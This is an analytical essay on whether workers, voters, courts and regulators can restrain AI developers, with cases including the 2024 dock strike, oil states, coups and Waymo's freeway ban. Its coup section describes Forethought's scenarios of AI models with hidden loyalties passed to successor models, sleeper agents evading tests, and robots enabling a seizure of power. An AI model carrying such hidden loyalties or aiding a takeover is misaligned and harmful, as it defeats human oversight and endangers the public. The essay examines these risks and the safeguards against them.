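A dock strike also puts pressure on the port operator, and only indirectly on the developer. The port can pass that pressure on if it can switch to another company's software, but a developer that supplies every port can probably ignore one angry customer. The developer's own employees have more direct leverage. In 2018 thousands of Google workers signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the American military, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. That kind of pressure works only while a developer's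 engineers are hard to replace.

### The American dock strike of 2024

In October 2024, 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) went on strike for three days at ports on the American east and Gulf coasts. The strike raised shipping prices and left cargo waiting at about three dozen ports, according to Maritime Professional's *U.S. Dockworkers Ratify New Six-year Contract*. The union suspended the strike in return for a 62% pay rise over six years, raising the top hourly wage from $39 to $63, according to Fortune's *Dock workers reach agreement to end strike* (2025). The agreement depended on a settlement about automation by mid-January.

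The Maritime Executive's *ILA Members Ratify 6 Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology* reports that the union had insisted it would accept neither automation nor semi-automation. The union got less than that in its *Master Contract* with USMX, the employers' group. Ports may not build fully automated terminals or use fully automated container-handling equipment before October 2030. The contract defines "fully automated" as "devoid of human interaction", so the ban still allows machines that do most of the work under human supervision. Cranes that move containers between ship and shore may not be operated remotely. Remote operation is allowed for cranes that stack containers in the yard, but newly deployed ones need at least one operator per machine whenever ships and trucks are both being served.

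For other new technology, the union has a right to negotiate but no final veto. The port and the local union have 120 days to agree on staffing and protections. If they fail, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the matter, after which it goes to binding arbitration. If an audit finds a port in breach, the port pays $10,000 a day, which is what the imaginary port would earn from 50 containers. If the port refuses to acknowledge the breach, the union may withhold labour, which is a much more serious threat but works only as long as the port needs that labour.

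Members approved the contract by nearly 99%, according to the union (ILA, 2025). Through it, workers restrained companies without Congress having to pass a law. Until the contract expires, a developer can't sell these ports a crane that needs no people. But three things helped the union. It struck along the whole coast from Maine to Texas, so shipping companies couldn't easily use a neighboring port. It had political support from Donald Trump, then president-elect, who met its leaders and spoke out against port automation. And it acted while ports still needed tens of thousands of people.

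The contract also keeps a payment from an earlier round of automation. Shipping containers let ports load a ship with far fewer workers. Since 1960, employers have paid a royalty of a dollar per ton on containerised cargo that union members did not pack or unpack, and the money tops up dockworkers' wages. A later royalty pays for their health care. The dockworkers used the bargaining power they had before containers to secure an income that has lasted for decades. But they have kept the power to stop the ships throughout, so nobody has yet seen how long such a royalty would last if they lost that power.

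### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, reach a conclusion similar to that of Kulveit and colleagues by looking at money. In their view, powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring them taxes or profits and can threaten their hold on power through elections or revolt. A government builds schools partly because educated citizens earn more and pay more tax. A technology company offers free meals because a programmer might otherwise leave.

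AI that could do almost any job would remove a government's financial reason to look after its people. Drago and Laine compare the result to a rentier state, a country whose government lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil and so can neglect its people. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil because it would not run out and, with good enough robots, would need hardly any workers. Oil still needs people to pump it, and because it runs out, rulers have a reason to develop the rest of the economy.

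Drago and Laine also answer the common reply that people will always want human teachers. Parents may well want them, but governments would have less reason to fund schools whose pupils will never earn taxable wages. Drago and Laine suggest a warning sign that anyone can check. If taxes on AI companies grew until public budgets resembled those of oil states, the curse would be taking hold. For comparison, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in 2022 in the average country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies.

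That change would matter for restraint even if the government still cared about its voters. If half its revenue came from three AI developers, it would lose a lot of money whenever a regulator ordered one of them to stop. That would give it a good reason not to use its formal authority over them, however strong that authority was.

### Pensioners and oil states

Pensioners have political power without working, which is a problem for any simple version of these arguments. In July 2024 the British government announced that it would stop paying a winter heating allowance to around 10 million of them. Although they had no labour to withdraw, the government restored the payment to about three-quarters of pensioners in June 2025, after the governing party had done badly in local elections.

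Pensioners show that a group can keep its influence after its members stop working. They vote in large numbers, own a good deal of property and have younger relatives who expect to grow old themselves. But other people still work and pay the taxes that fund their pensions. If machines did nearly all the work, almost everyone would be in the pensioners' position, and the government would no longer depend on a working majority. We can't infer from pensioners' influence today how much power votes would have then.

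Oil states come closer to that situation, and researchers have debated them for 25 years. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those with larger oil exports relative to their economies tended to be less democratic. One of his explanations was that governments with oil money can keep taxes low and spend generously, so people demand less of a say. Another was that the money pays for repression.

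Comparisons between countries can mislead. Saudi Arabia and Denmark, for example, differ in many ways besides oil, and any of these could explain why only one is a democracy. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore followed individual countries over time, using data from 1800 to 2006. They found no systematic tendency for countries to become less democratic as their resource income rose. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, also found no robust long-run effect of oil on three measures of democracy and political freedom. In Latin America the relationship may even be reversed. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites work by the political scientist Thad Dunning, who found that the region's oil-rich countries had been more democratic on average than their neighbours.

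Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that Haber and Menaldo's data do show a negative effect of oil on democracy, but only after governments nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the money, so rulers could not rely on it. If Andersen and Ross are right, the danger to democracy depends on who receives the income. AI profits that stayed with private developers might not free governments from depending on their citizens as oil income did, although they would make the developers much more powerful.

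The evidence is stronger for the narrower claim that oil wealth makes authoritarian governments last longer. Ross reached that conclusion in a later review of the research, according to Climate Diplomacy's *The Politics of the Resource Curse*. This doesn't show that oil wealth turns democracies into dictatorships. Drago and Laine themselves cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

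Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. It was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil, and it now has a public investment fund worth over $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine accept the example but doubt that many countries could copy it. Oil also provides only about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue, so the state still relies heavily on people who work and pay taxes. Norway shows that a democracy can handle a large income from a resource, but not that it can do so when the state no longer needs its workers.

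Even among dictatorships, resource income doesn't determine how well people live. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had about the same resource income per person between 1995 and 2014. From 1971 to 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose comparison Drago and Laine quote, attribute the difference partly to threats of revolt, which push rulers to share the money. Drago and Laine don't want to rely on revolt. A ruler who shares under threat can stop when the threat passes, and AI could help rulers find their opponents early.

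### What protest can do without a strike

The best-known evidence on mass protest comes from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). The book covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. Chenoweth and Stephan classed each as mainly violent or mainly nonviolent, and counted it as a success if it fully achieved its aim within about a year of its peak and had clearly contributed to the result. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%.

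Chenoweth and Stephan attribute much of the difference to participation. The average nonviolent campaign had around 200,000 members, roughly four times as many as the average violent one. Large campaigns draw in people the government relies on, including civil servants, shopkeepers and relatives of soldiers. This offers some hope that the public could restrain a powerful developer, but the finding should be discounted somewhat. The list includes only movements that had already grown large, so it mostly omits those that police crushed early. Chenoweth later found that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns had fallen to about a third in the 2010s. And all the campaigns targeted governments or occupiers, whereas a robot maker might be on the other side of the world.

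The most important gap in the headline figures, for bargaining power, is that they don't separate the effect of crowds from the effect of withheld work. In Iran in 1978, millions of people marched against the Shah, and striking oil workers cut the country's output by more than half within weeks. The Shah's oil income still depended on the people who pumped the oil. If robots had run the wells, the marchers might still have won, because many soldiers were unwilling to keep shooting at them, but they would have lost one of their strongest forms of pressure. The 53% success rate comes from societies that needed their people's work, so it would be risky to assume the same rate for a society that didn't.

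### Jedlička's reply

The philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks this way of arguing treats the public as passive. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he examines Kulveit and colleagues' scenario together with a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many moderate harms from AI build up until society collapses. He points out that the many feedback loops in both scenarios all make things worse. For example, job losses weaken workers, which makes further job losses easier. Neither scenario includes the opposite kind of loop, in which job losses make workers angry enough to stop the process. He calls this a form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society merely adjusts.

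He describes several ways in which society could push back or change direction:

- People act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not it's true. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. In the same way, a widespread belief that AI will take everyone's job could produce strikes and new laws long before it takes them.
- Angry people organise, and so do their opponents. Jedlička imagines a movement of people who have lost work or independence to AI, facing a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose incomes depend on it.
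- Countries differ. The European Union's labour protections, the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy and America's lighter regulation could lead to different outcomes, so a loss of influence in one place need not become global.
- Early decisions can lock in good arrangements as well as bad ones.
- People react emotionally to machines. Some resist anything that limits their freedom. Others become attached, as in an experiment that he cites by Nozawa and colleagues, in which children formed strong bonds with robots within days, although the robots couldn't speak.

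Attachment to robots could work against restraint, because a family that loves its robot would probably fight a regulator's attempt to take it away. Jedlička claims that the mechanisms together make a smooth, unopposed slide into powerlessness unlikely, not that every one of them helps the public. He uses "social singularity" to mean a point at which the mere expectation of very powerful AI disrupts society so much that it changes how AI develops.

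His historical examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, farm labourers who broke threshing machines in the early 1830s. He concedes that their direct effect was often short-lived, which may understate what the Swing riots achieved. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, in *Captain Swing* (1969), judged that threshing machines did not return on the old scale, although the courts sent hundreds of rioters to Australia. More recently, the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023 lasted almost five months and won limits on how studios may use AI to write scripts.

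Jedlička acknowledges the limits of his argument. Current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI, and a failed uprising can strengthen the people it was aimed at. Past societies often corrected themselves in time, but nobody should assume that this one will, and control could still be lost for good. He also allows that events might follow the gradual scenarios for years or decades before unrest breaks out. If resistance comes after decades of automation, people will have the least labour left to withhold.

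Jedlička's criticism of Kulveit and colleagues is only partly fair. They say little about organised conflict, and where they discuss revolt, they mostly expect automated security forces to prevent it. But they do consider that people might notice the problem and act together. They answer that any rule that protects human influence by giving up profit also rewards whoever evades it, and that countries that adopt such rules may fall behind those that don't. Jedlička would need to explain why organised anger overcomes those incentives, and he doesn't specify when it would.

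### What each side would have to show

No society has run without human labour, so both sides argue from partial comparisons. Kulveit and colleagues, and Drago and Laine, would have to show that an established democracy responds less to its voters as it depends less on their work and taxes, even when elections stay free. Evidence from oil states does not settle this, because the clearest findings concern dictatorships. Changes within one country would be better evidence. If taxes on AI companies rose from a tenth to a third of a state's revenue, researchers could check whether the state began refusing popular demands that it used to grant. Anyone calling the loss of influence irreversible would also have to show that people could not regain it later, for example by voting to reserve certain jobs for humans.

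People will very likely resist, but Jedlička also needs either cases in which people won against an entrenched industry that no longer needed them, or good reasons to expect resistance early, while the industry still needs them. The British pensioners won against a government that needed their votes, and the dockworkers against ports that needed their labour.

The dockworkers' contract expires on 30 September 2030, and its ban on full automation will end then unless the union wins it again. What happens will be a modest test of whether workers keep bargaining power. If robots can run a port by then and the union still renews the ban, that would be evidence that political support and organisation can make up for much of the lost labour power. If the ban lapses because employers can keep cargo moving through a strike, that would support the argument of Kulveit and colleagues.

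## Whether robots could let a company or a ruler defy enforcement

Courts and governments depend on people to carry out their orders. If a judge orders a robot maker to close a factory and the company refuses, the court can fine it and freeze its accounts. If it still refuses, police officers have to go and lock the doors. To stop them, the company would need guards willing to fight the police and go to prison for their employer, and it would probably find very few.

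A president who wants to ignore a court also needs officers who will obey him instead of the law. If machines could do the work of guards, police and soldiers, neither the company nor the president would have to persuade people to do it.

### Why a coup needs willing soldiers

A coup is an illegal seizure of state power, by soldiers or by a sitting leader who removes the limits on his power. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain military coups. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so each tries to be on the winning side. The plotters therefore have to convince the army that they have already won. They capture a radio station and announce their victory, or they gather the generals, declare that everyone in the room has agreed, and wait to see if anyone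 objects. A tenth of the army can be enough if the rest believe the coup has already succeeded.

Commanders deciding whether to join a coup watch each other. If a plot needs ten of them, the tenth is much more likely to join once the other nine seem to have joined. If each instead had a one in five chance of joining and decided independently, all ten would join about once in ten million attempts. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) mentions more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and the commanders' influence on each other helps explain how plotters carried them out.

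In established democracies the same pressure works against plotters. Davidson says American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too, so a commander who joined a plot would expect to end up alone. If robots that obeyed one person had replaced the troops of all ten commanders, only that person would have to decide whether to go ahead.

### Three routes to a seizure of power

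Forethought's report, which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about AI that doesn't exist yet. Such AI would surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and it could control robots that fully replace soldiers. The report describes three ways this AI could free a small group from needing supporters.

Robots could openly obey a single leader. In one scenario, an army rushes to buy robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival country, and the head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developer trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority when they conflict. If he later ordered them to surround the legislature, they might obey. Davidson thinks current American law might allow robots that simply follow the president's instructions.

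To stage a coup with robots, a leader needs robots that can do a soldier's job without supervision, and an army that has already deployed many of them. They don't need to replace the whole army, because a few battalions have been enough in past coups. Software alone could also help him take power, by replacing officials who might refuse to target his opponents.

Machines could instead have a loyalty that their owners don't know about. The main danger is that the head of an AI company could replace his engineers with AI systems that obey him and tell them to build a hidden loyalty into the next model. Each model would pass the loyalty to its successor, until one designed or ran the army's robots. This would require AI to do AI research with hardly any human staff, and the loyalty would have to survive the army's tests. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until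 they can act on it. But Forethought acknowledges that deception by today's models is basic and easy to discover, and that building a hidden loyalty into a leading model unnoticed would currently be very difficult.

Davidson argues in the AXRP interview that it would be enough for 10% of the robots to have the hidden loyalty if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Doing nothing would help whoever moved first, even though it sounds like a cautious default for a military robot.

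A group that kept the most capable AI to itself could also seize power even if the army had no robots at the start. It might hack military systems, design new weapons or outmanoeuvre its opponents in ordinary politics. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government tries to break up an AI company that owns huge numbers of factories and general-purpose robots. The chief executive orders the robots to build an army of tiny drones, which neutralise key officials and patrol the capital.

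To defy enforcement with robots, a company or ruler would need a very large lead in AI over every rival and government, and factories that could make weapons without workers who might report it. If several companies and a government had AI of similar quality, they could restrain each other. Forethought expects such a lead to become more likely as costs rise and AI speeds up its own development, but its scenarios describe how a coup could happen without estimating its probability.

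### Restraining a company without empowering a ruler

A developer might use its robots to resist the state, or a government might use a developer's robots against its own public. Measures that protect against the developer can make the government more dangerous to the public.

Suppose a country has 60,000 police and soldiers, and 500,000 robots that run one developer's software. Parliament worries that the developer might use the robots to resist a court order, so it passes a law that lets the president take command of them in an emergency. The developer can no longer turn them against the police. But the president can now command all 500,000 in an emergency, and he may also be the one who decides what counts as an emergency.

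A power to stop the robots would be safer than a power to command them, because a stopped robot can't arrest anyone. The president could still misuse it, for example by stopping only the robots that print an opposition newspaper. Parliament could require a judge's consent, although that would slow the response to a developer that really was resisting.

Proposals to bring the most advanced AI development into one government project involve a similar trade-off. According to Forethought, this could improve security and reduce dangerous racing between companies. It would also give a few officials exclusive access to the best AI, and no outside organisation would have enough expertise to check that AI for hidden loyalties. Forethought therefore advises against centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. Keeping governments weak also carries a risk, because a police force with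 no robots might have to face a company that has thousands.

### What a robot force would need

Present robots fall well short of what a company or ruler would need to defy enforcement. A force that could do so would have to be useful in a fight, obey a single authority, keep itself powered and repaired, and face no stronger opponent willing to stop it.

#### Military trials in 2026

The best-known military humanoid is the Phantom MK-1, made by Foundation, an American startup whose investors include Eric Trump, a son of the president. *Two humanoid soldier robots delivered to Ukraine by US company* (Levytska, 2026) reported that Foundation had sent two of them to Ukraine in February, initially for reconnaissance near the front. A later CNBC report, relayed in the Zambian Observer's *Ukraine begins testing humanoid combat robots from the US*, describes them carrying cargo. The robots could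 lift only 20 kilograms, were not waterproof and had poor battery life.

Foundation has $24 million in American military research contracts, but these pay for trials, not mass purchases, according to 24 Канал's *США планують масово виробляти гуманоїдних роботів, які підуть попереду солдатів*. The company has deployed around ten humanoids and can build 300 to 500 a year, its chief executive said in Hindustan Times' *Forget Robot Workers, This Company Wants to Build Soldiers*. It once aimed to build 10,000 by the end of 2026. The company still expects humanoids may become weapons by 2027, according to Euronews' *When will humanoid robots go to war?* (2026).

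Nine finalists showed their technology at the U.S. Army's own test in September at Quantico, a Marine Corps base in Virginia, according to LB.ua's *Армія США обрала п'ятьох переможців конкурсу з робототехніки xTechHumanoid* (2026). A robot called Alex, from IHMC Robotics, followed voice commands across a field and walked through woods while a person steered it. It failed to shovel dirt into a bucket, then collapsed and was removed on a gurney. IHMC was one of the five winners. One of its researchers said in Military Times' *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots* (2026) that each of the Army's requirements was beyond current technology. For example, no robot can run at 28 miles an hour with a 50-pound load and keep working for 24 hours. The follow-on contracts total at most $1.25 million, a tiny sum by military standards, according to U.S. Army's *xTechHumanoid competition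 militarizes humanoid technology for Soldiers*.

China has far more humanoids. Reuters reviewed more than 100 Chinese military and industry records and found growing research but no evidence of an armed humanoid in an operational unit, according to The Indian Express' *From dance floor to war*. Researchers at a Chinese military university modelled six robots helping soldiers clear a building, using equipment they expected within five to ten years. Chinese robot dogs have moved ahead of infantry in a training assault, according to 24 Канал. According to Robo Daily's *French army hopes for combat-ready robots by 2040*, France has also tested legged robots, but it hopes for combat-ready machines only by 2040 and expects to use robots for logistics first.

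Machines without legs are much more useful. Ground robots in Ukraine carried out more than 7,000 missions in January 2026, including moving supplies and evacuating the wounded, according to Infostart's *Már az ukrán hadszíntéren vannak a humanoid robotok* (2026). In August the U.S. Army chose six suppliers of autonomous vehicles for similar work (John, *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations*, 2026). Ukraine also launches up to 9,000 drones a day, and some can attack without human control when radio links fail.

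A company that wanted to fight off the police would therefore do better with drones than with humanoids. But drones can't easily search a house, guard a prisoner or run an office, so humanoids would probably matter more to a ruler who wanted to govern without people's cooperation than to anyone trying to win a battle.

#### Command, energy and rivals

Developers come closest to meeting the requirement for a single command, because they can often update or direct a whole fleet remotely. Military software is also moving toward a single command. In a February test by the American company Scout AI, seven software agents received a target vehicle's last known location, then found and destroyed it without further human help, according to The Independent (Uganda)'s *Rise of the AI soldiers* (2026). But an enemy who hacked a single command could hijack the entire force.

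Energy is a bigger obstacle. A humanoid needs a few kilowatts, according to the founder of Hydroplane, which won a prize for a portable power system. Running 1,000 of them around the clock at two kilowatts each would take 48,000 kilowatt-hours a day. If the police cut off a rebellious company's electricity, its generators would burn roughly 13,000 litres of diesel a day, so a tanker would have to get past the police every two or three days.

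The robots would also need constant repair. A humanoid has about 20 motors, and a minor fault in one can disable the whole robot. If each motor had a one in a thousand chance of failing on any day, about 20 of the 1,000 robots would break down each day. The company would need a large stock of parts and either loyal mechanics or robots that could repair other robots. Foundation still buys some of its robot parts from China.

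Even a well-supplied company would have to face the army. A rebellious general can claim that other units support him, and soldiers may believe it. A robot maker can't plausibly claim such support unless the army's own machines already obey the company. To resist the army, a developer would therefore probably need hidden loyalties in those machines, a successful hack or an enormous lead in weapons.

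A ruler would find most of these conditions easier to meet:

| Condition | Developer resisting the state | Ruler using a developer's machines |
|---|---|---|
| Useful in a fight | The robots must beat the police and then the army | The robots need to do only the jobs that people refuse |
| One command | The developer may already have it through its software | The ruler needs the developer's help or a way to take over |
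| Energy and repair | The developer needs its own fuel and parts | The ruler can use the state's power stations and depots |
| No stronger rival | The army is the rival | The army may help or stand aside |

Foundation says it is in "very close contact" with the Department of Homeland Security about humanoid patrols on America's southern border, according to The Independent (Uganda). These are only talks, and patrolling a border is ordinary government work, but a deployment would give a government experience in using humanoids for work that police officers can refuse to do.

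### A company with a larger army than its state

One company, the English East India Company, has already had the means to fight a war. Queen Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 to trade with Asia, and within about two centuries it ruled much of India. By the early 1800s it had around 200,000 soldiers, about twice as many as the British army, according to William Dalrymple's *The Anarchy* (2019). It used them to conquer territory in Asia but never to fight the British government, even as the government repeatedly took away its powers.

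Parliament got its leverage over the East India Company from the company's charter and debts. The charter granted a monopoly for a limited time, so the company had to keep asking Parliament to renew it. After the company ran short of money and sought a loan in 1772, Parliament lent it £1.4 million the next year, limited its dividends and made its directors show ministers their correspondence about government, war and revenue in India. From 1784 a board of ministers could overrule the directors on how they governed India. Parliament ended most of the company's monopoly in 1813 and its remaining trade in 1833.

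In 1857 most of the Indian regiments in the East India Company's Bengal army rebelled. British troops and Indian soldiers who had stayed loyal put down the rebellion with great brutality, and in 1858 Parliament transferred the company's territory and army to the Crown. The company opposed the transfer with a petition drafted by its employee, the philosopher John Stuart Mill.

Britain was slow to restrain the company, partly because many members of Parliament owned its shares. A bill to take control of the company failed in 1783 after the king and the company's allies campaigned against it. Britain eventually succeeded even though the company had the bigger army, but the people living under that army couldn't restrain the company themselves. Britain's restraint also did little for Indians. The company went on collecting taxes during the Bengal famine of 1769 to 1770, which probably killed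 millions of people, and in 1858 one government that Indians hadn't chosen replaced another.

The comparison with AI developers fails in two important ways. The company's army was months from Britain by sea, and the Royal Navy controlled the route, whereas a developer's robots could be in the same city as the government. The army's officers also had ties that robots lack. They were British, with families and property at home, and would almost certainly have refused to fight their own country.

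Soldiers also had a say in who commanded them. When the government moved the company's European troops into the royal army without asking them, so many objected that it let about 10,000 leave. Control of a robot army could be transferred by changing passwords, which would make the army easier to take from a defiant company but also easier for a ruler to misuse afterwards.

A company's dependence on credit may help predict whether it would defy enforcement. A developer that needs loans, customers and chips has a lot to lose from defiance, unless its robots can supply everything it needs.

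### Safeguards, and whether a leader could remove them

Forethought wants safeguards in place before AI can meaningfully help with a coup. An army should buy its robots from several suppliers, so that if one supplier's robots were secretly loyal to someone, they wouldn't be enough to seize power. Those suppliers would also need to use AI from different developers, because a model they all shared could give all their robots the same secret loyalty.

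Military robots should obey the law rather than a person. A robot that reliably refused illegal orders might be a better safeguard than a frightened young soldier. But in a constitutional crisis, two authorities may disagree about what is legal, and a leader could use capable AI to prepare a persuasive legal case for an order. Forethought tentatively suggests a simpler rule, under which autonomous weapons never fire on citizens at home and only human soldiers deal with a rebellion. Those soldiers could still refuse to shoot at other citizens.

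Forethought also wants to limit how much force one person commands. If an army has 10,000 robots and each junior officer controls 50, a general who wants to use all of them needs the cooperation of 200 officers. Even a coup with a tenth of the robots would need 20 willing officers. Alternatively, orders to large groups of robots could require approval from several officials, and a court could veto them. Both arrangements could slow an army down, so generals might drop them in a war.

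A leader powerful enough to attempt a coup might remove the safeguards first. Forethought acknowledges this risk but thinks the safeguards would still help. A government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own. Other powerful people would lose influence if the safeguards were removed, so they might block the change. And some leaders who would take power if it were easy might never make the effort to create the opportunity.

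The point about terms of service is weak, because a government can drop a supplier whose terms it dislikes, as the Trump administration did with Anthropic in February 2026. Having several suppliers protects against hidden loyalties, but it also makes dropping one easier.

The point about opportunists is more convincing, because dismantling a command structure takes time and is hard to hide. If a president tried to replace the 200 officers with a direct link to his office, the officers would know and could alert legislators and courts. As long as the army needed people for most of its work, soldiers could refuse to go along. Once robots had taken over that work, the officers' warning would be much less useful.

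## Ordering machines already in use out of service

Most companies obey an official order or contest it at a hearing, and a robot maker that fights off the police is an extreme case. A regulator's power then depends on which orders the law allows it to give, and on whether the company must prove that its machines are safe or the regulator must prove that they are dangerous. Most of the evidence comes from driverless taxis, because regulators have already had to stop some of them.

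### Permits, operating restrictions and recalls

Under a permit system, a developer needs permission before its machines may operate, and the authority that grants it can later narrow, suspend or withdraw it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new permit rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a developer must submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe. It must also do enough testing "to satisfy the department" that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. For an ordinary-sized car, that means at least 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). If the evidence is inconclusive,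 the cars stay off the road. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, points out that the rules don't define "unreasonable risk", so a lot depends on the DMV's judgment.

An operating restriction removes part of what a permit allows. The DMV can reduce the number of cars, close an area or a type of road to them, shorten their hours or require a person on board. It usually has to give 30 days' notice, but if it finds an imminent hazard, the restriction takes effect at once. The company can then ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days, but the company has to obey the restriction in the meantime. The DMV needs grounds to impose a restriction, and the company then has to show that it has fixed the problem.

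A recall requires a company to repair or withdraw a product already sold or in use, and companies often comply by updating its software. American carmakers certify their own cars and don't need approval from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, before selling them. A company that finds a safety defect must report and fix it. NHTSA can order a recall if the company refuses, but the government has to prove that the defect exists if the company fights the order in court.

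| Tool | Who has to prove what | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | The company must satisfy the regulator that the machine is safe enough | The machine stays out of use |
| Operating restriction | The regulator needs grounds to impose it, and the company must then show that it has fixed the problem | The machine keeps running before the order, but the restriction stays in force after it |
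| Recall | The company must fix the defects it finds, and the regulator must prove any that the company disputes | The machine usually stays in use |

California's robotaxi permits have no expiry date. A company keeps its permit until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up, whereas the East India Company had to keep asking Parliament to renew its charter. The DMV gets another chance to refuse when a company wants to expand, because the company must apply again before its cars can use a new area or type of road, or drive more than 15 miles an hour faster than the permit allows.

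The DMV's rules also make federal recalls more effective. If NHTSA has an open recall of a car's driving software, the DMV can suspend the affected cars immediately. The owner of an ordinary car can ignore a recall letter for years, but a developer that sells driverless cars to the public must prevent the cars from driving themselves until they have the latest safety updates.

### Waymo's freeway incidents

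Waymo began driving on California's freeways in November 2025. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Some had failed to recognise the construction zone, or the software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo's safety committee restricted freeway driving the next day.

On 8 June a more senior board at Waymo decided on a recall, and on 17 June the company filed the first version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The recall covered all 3,871 Waymo vehicles that could drive on freeways without a driver. Waymo owned them all, so it had no customers to notify. According to the updated filing that NHTSA received on 2 July, the company began installing new software on 16 June and had updated the whole fleet by 29 June. It had started returning cars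 to freeways on 25 June. Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that public freeway rides resumed in late July.

The DMV then approved a larger service area and a new vehicle model for Waymo. The California Public Utilities Commission, the state's other robotaxi regulator, accepted the company's updated passenger safety plan on 14 August in its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

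On 5 November three Waymos entered a closed construction zone on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. On 11 November California's DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any of the state's freeways. Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its other markets the same day, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) notes that the public heard about the order only on 17 November.

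#### How quickly the regulator acted

The DMV issued a binding order six days after the incident on Route 101. That is fast for a government agency, and it was possible partly because the April rules let the department close the freeways to Waymo without taking away the whole permit. But the DMV was responding to a pattern of "recurring incursions" that it had known about before November, and the order came 177 days after the incidents of 18 May.

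Waymo said its own committee decided on the halt in May. But the DMV said the November incidents came despite a "prior restriction", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, so the department may have had some part in the May halt. If it didn't, Waymo's committee acted within a day, well before any regulator. A company that stops its own cars that quickly is behaving responsibly, but it can also decide when to start them again.

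#### Why Waymo obeyed

Waymo had much more to lose by refusing the order than by obeying it. The company has more than 1,000 robotaxis in Los Angeles alone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), out of a fleet of between 3,000 and 4,000. Waymo could have lost its statewide permit if it had defied the DMV. By obeying, it kept its business on ordinary streets and lost only the freeway rides, which it offered in five of its 15 metropolitan areas.

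California had no authority over Waymo's cars in Arizona, Texas or Florida, but Waymo stopped freeway rides there, saying it wanted to evaluate its performance. Its cars in those states ran the same software, so it may also have wanted to avoid the risk of having to explain a crash in Phoenix a week after California had called its freeway driving an "imminent hazard". One large state can therefore sometimes restrain a developer across the country, at least as long as Congress leaves states free to make such rules.

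But Waymo could return to the freeways in Phoenix before it satisfied California's authorities, because Arizona's authorities had not ordered it to stop. The halt outside California is therefore weaker evidence that authorities can restrain a developer than the halt inside the state.

#### The failure of the first fix

Waymo's recall reached the entire fleet in 13 days, which would have been impossible if mechanics had to repair each car by hand. The company decided what the defect was, wrote the new software and judged it good enough for the cars to return to the freeways, but less than five months later its cars were driving into construction zones again.

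This may not be an isolated case. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because they had passed school buses that were letting children on or off. In November NHTSA opened an investigation into a software fix for that behaviour, according to Dnistran, in *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban*. (Dnistran also calls the incident on Interstate 280 unrelated to California's order, but the DMV cited it as one of the reasons.)

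By 23 November Waymo had sent its fleet another update, according to KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026). SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* (2026) reports that the company filed two more recalls within days of the ban. This time Waymo needs more than new software to return to California's freeways. It has to show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, and the department has given no date for a decision.

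Restrictions like this can also do harm. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and it reported no injuries or collisions in the Route 101 incidents. If the cars are that much safer, some passengers who switch to a human driver will be worse off. But an average over all of Waymo's driving is weak evidence of how its cars behave at 65 miles an hour near a road crew. The DMV closed freeways to the cars and left the streets open, which seems a reasonable response to a fault it had seen mainly on freeways.

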